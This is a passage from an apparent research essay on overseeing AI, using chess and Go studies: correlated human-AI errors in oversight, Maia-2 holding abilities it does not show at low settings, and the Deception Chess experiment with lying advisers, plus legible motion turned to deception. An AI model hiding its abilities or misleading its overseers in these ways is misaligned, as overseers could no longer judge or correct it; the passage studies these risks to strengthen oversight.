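Familiar behaviour can also lead people to assume that an AI has human strengths and limits that it lacks. Superhuman Go programs have lost to much weaker players through mistakes that no competent human would make. Someone who had watched one win hundreds of games would have had no reason to look for such a weakness. These programs were built for strength, but a program built to imitate people can have the same problem, because its likeness to them is tested mainly on positions from human games.

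Saßmannshausen and Wagener (2026) make a similar point about language models in *Rethink Your Mental Model in the Age of Generative AI*. They argue that expectations from human teamwork mislead people about systems that are superhuman at some tasks and fail unexpectedly at others. People can usually assume that a human colleague who solved a hard problem can solve an easier one of the same kind. The paper is a theoretical synthesis and doesn't test whether a more human-like style makes people more likely to misapply such expectations to AI.

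A partner's style can change what people believe about it. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) describes an experiment in which 142 people played a communication game with another person or with a language model. With its default instructions, 12% of the model's partners thought it was human. When it was instructed to communicate like a person, 59% did, compared with 84% of those whose partner was a person. These instructions also made the model's turns shorter and slightly more accurate, so people's better impression of it was partly deserved. Participants still rated human partners higher on every question in the exit survey.

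In the Hanabi experiments, too, people's opinions of a partner depended only weakly on the team's score. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) reports that predictable and legible motion improved performance on a shared physical task and increased trust and comfort. But the thesis also extends the mathematics of legibility to deception. A robot that can calculate which movement reveals its goal can also calculate which one suggests a different goal, so an observer can be confident about an AI's aim and still be wrong.

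### Shared blind spots

If an AI makes the same mistakes as its overseer, the overseer will miss more of them. Suppose each gets 20% of decisions wrong when working alone. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4% of decisions, and those errors go uncorrected. If the overseer is instead wrong on 60% of the decisions the AI gets wrong, the uncorrected share rises to 12%, although neither has become less accurate.

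*Modeling the Centaur* found that the chess engine Maia chose captures and checks more often than Leela did, which fits a human bias towards aggressive moves. This bias is one reason people overlook good quiet moves, so a human overseer checking Maia's choice of a tempting capture may overlook the same quiet alternative.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured how often people and an AI get the same questions wrong, using 3,957 questions relevant to supervising AI. Some asked whether a model was being deceptive or whether an agent's plan was unsafe, and others tested factual knowledge or reasoning. The researchers collected answers from 416 people and combined them into committees of three. The committees were right 62.5% of the time and the language model Claude Sonnet 65.3%. Both were wrong on 22% of the questions, compared with the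 13% expected if their errors were independent.

On 12.7% of all questions, the committees were right and Sonnet was wrong. Sonnet's errors overlapped more with those of Gemini, another language model, than with people's. The correlation was 0.60 between the two models and 0.41 between people and models. A person was therefore potentially a more useful check on Sonnet than a second model. People would probably be less useful for checking an AI that imitated their errors, though Shi and colleagues didn't test one.

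Shi and colleagues also found that AI assistance may bring people's errors closer to the model's. When Sonnet offered raters three possible answers with reasons, the committees' overall accuracy fell only slightly, to 61.7%, but their accuracy on the questions Sonnet had got wrong by itself fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. When Gemini instead split each task into smaller parts, the corresponding figure fell from 36.2% to 21.8%, even though overall accuracy rose to 64.5%. They caution that these are observational comparisons, so the assistance may not be the whole cause.

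When people and an AI make different errors, combining their answers helps only if somebody can tell whose answer to trust. Shi and colleagues tried many ways of choosing between the human and AI answers based on confidence. On average, the best of these did 0.3 points worse than whichever source was better on its own. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), an earlier study, reported a gain of 0.4 points over the AI alone, although people were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of questions.

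Human-like play also limits an AI's strength, even when oversight works perfectly. An overseer can reject a bad move, but usually can't supply a brilliant one that the engine never proposes. The skill-compatible agents lost most of their ordinary games against Leela, and an engine confined to moves that people would play could not have taught grandmasters AlphaZero's bishop detour. Weaker play may be acceptable in a game, but where the result matters more, people may prefer a stronger AI that they understand less well. The overseer would then still have to deal with unfamiliar moves.

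### What Maia-2 represents when it plays badly

The argument from known limits assumes that a weak player's moves show what the player is capable of. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao and colleagues tested this for Maia-2, which uses a single network to imitate players at many levels. They collected 1.15 million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at its lowest rating setting but finds the best move at higher ones. At low settings, the network may stop representing the important features of the position, or it may still represent them but with less influence on the move.

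Jiao and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that detect a fact about the position from the network's internal numbers, for 172 concepts, such as whether a piece on a particular square has more attackers than defenders. Half the test positions contained the concept, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The probes averaged about 96% accuracy at every rating setting. Probes trained at the highest setting were still about 93% accurate at the lowest, so the network represents these concepts in much the same way whichever level it imitates.

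The researchers then retrained only the network's last layer, which converts the internal numbers into moves and contains 8.2% of the parameters. They made a separate copy of this layer for each of 71 concepts. At settings below 1200, the share of positions in which Maia-2 chose the best move rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. The share still reached 80.0% when they trained the new layers only on internal numbers from the highest setting. The rest of the network had not changed, so it must already have contained the information needed for the better moves.

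Amplifying the internal features most closely associated with each concept, without retraining any part of Maia-2, raised the share of best moves at the lowest settings to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% for amplifying random features.

The stable probe results are less surprising given that an early part of Maia-2's network processes the board before the ratings have any effect, so every setting starts with the same features. Representing a threat also helps the network predict that a weak player will overlook it. The 82.8% doesn't mean that the 1100 setting has the hidden ability of a strong all-round player, because each new layer specialised in positions where one particular concept mattered and mostly did worse than the original on positions involving other concepts. The concepts also describe the current board, not plans several moves long, so the experiment doesn't show that Maia-2 can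 calculate like an expert.

Even so, the result is strong evidence against inferring an AI's abilities from its behaviour at one setting. Somebody who watched Maia-2 play at 1100 might conclude that it cannot detect an attacked piece, even though a fairly small change would make it respond to the attack. An overseer who treats the rating setting as a limit on the engine's abilities may be unprepared when conditions change.

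Maia-2 plays badly at low skill settings because its developers trained it to predict the moves of weak players. Jiao and colleagues recommend testing AI systems under several conditions and checking whether small interventions reveal stronger performance. They don't claim that language models imitate weaker people as Maia-2 does, or that a weak answer indicates deliberate concealment.

### Advisers who may be lying

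An overseer may also have to deal with an AI that deliberately gives bad advice. *Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) describes an attempt to study this with people in place of the AIs. A weak player receives advice from three stronger players, knowing that some of them may be lying. One adviser wants the player to win and the other two want the player to lose, but all three try to seem honest. Zane organised only two games, so they are closer to case studies than to an experiment.

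In the first game, the player was rated very roughly 800 to 900, and the advisers were several hundred points stronger. Zane estimated the opponent, a chess program, at 1200 to 1300. The player won after about two and a half hours, but afterwards thought there was a 70% chance that one of the liars was the honest adviser.

The player focused on judging the moves instead of the advisers, took agreement among all three as a good sign, and avoided risky positions. The player found it much easier to compare suggested moves than to come up with good ones. This supports the idea that people can evaluate advice they couldn't have produced, but the liars also gave mostly good advice early on to win trust. One liar had expected more time for sabotage and thought another 15 moves might have been enough.

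The advisers' own mistakes confused matters further. Zane, the honest adviser, once recommended a queen move that would have been a serious mistake. A liar who thought the move was good argued against it by inventing a danger to the queen, and the danger turned out to be real. Good advice can also look dishonest to a player who is too weak to see why it works. Zane later correctly recommended pushing a pawn to reach a simple winning endgame, but the player rejected the idea because giving up the pawn looked suspicious.

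In the second game, the player was new to chess, the advisers were rated about 1900, and the player lost. In the decisive position, a lying adviser suggested capturing a rook, which allowed the opponent to take the player's queen. The honest adviser called the capture a horrible blunder, but the player was short of time and made it anyway. Afterwards, the player was sure that the adviser who had suggested it was a liar. The player had also misread chess notation several times and hadn't realised that there were two liars, so the larger gap in skill may not have been the main reason for the loss.

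Zane considered the first game mildly encouraging and the second somewhat worrying, and two games can't support a much stronger conclusion. The advisers were people who explained their reasons in ordinary language, but that familiarity didn't stop the player from trusting the wrong one in the first game.
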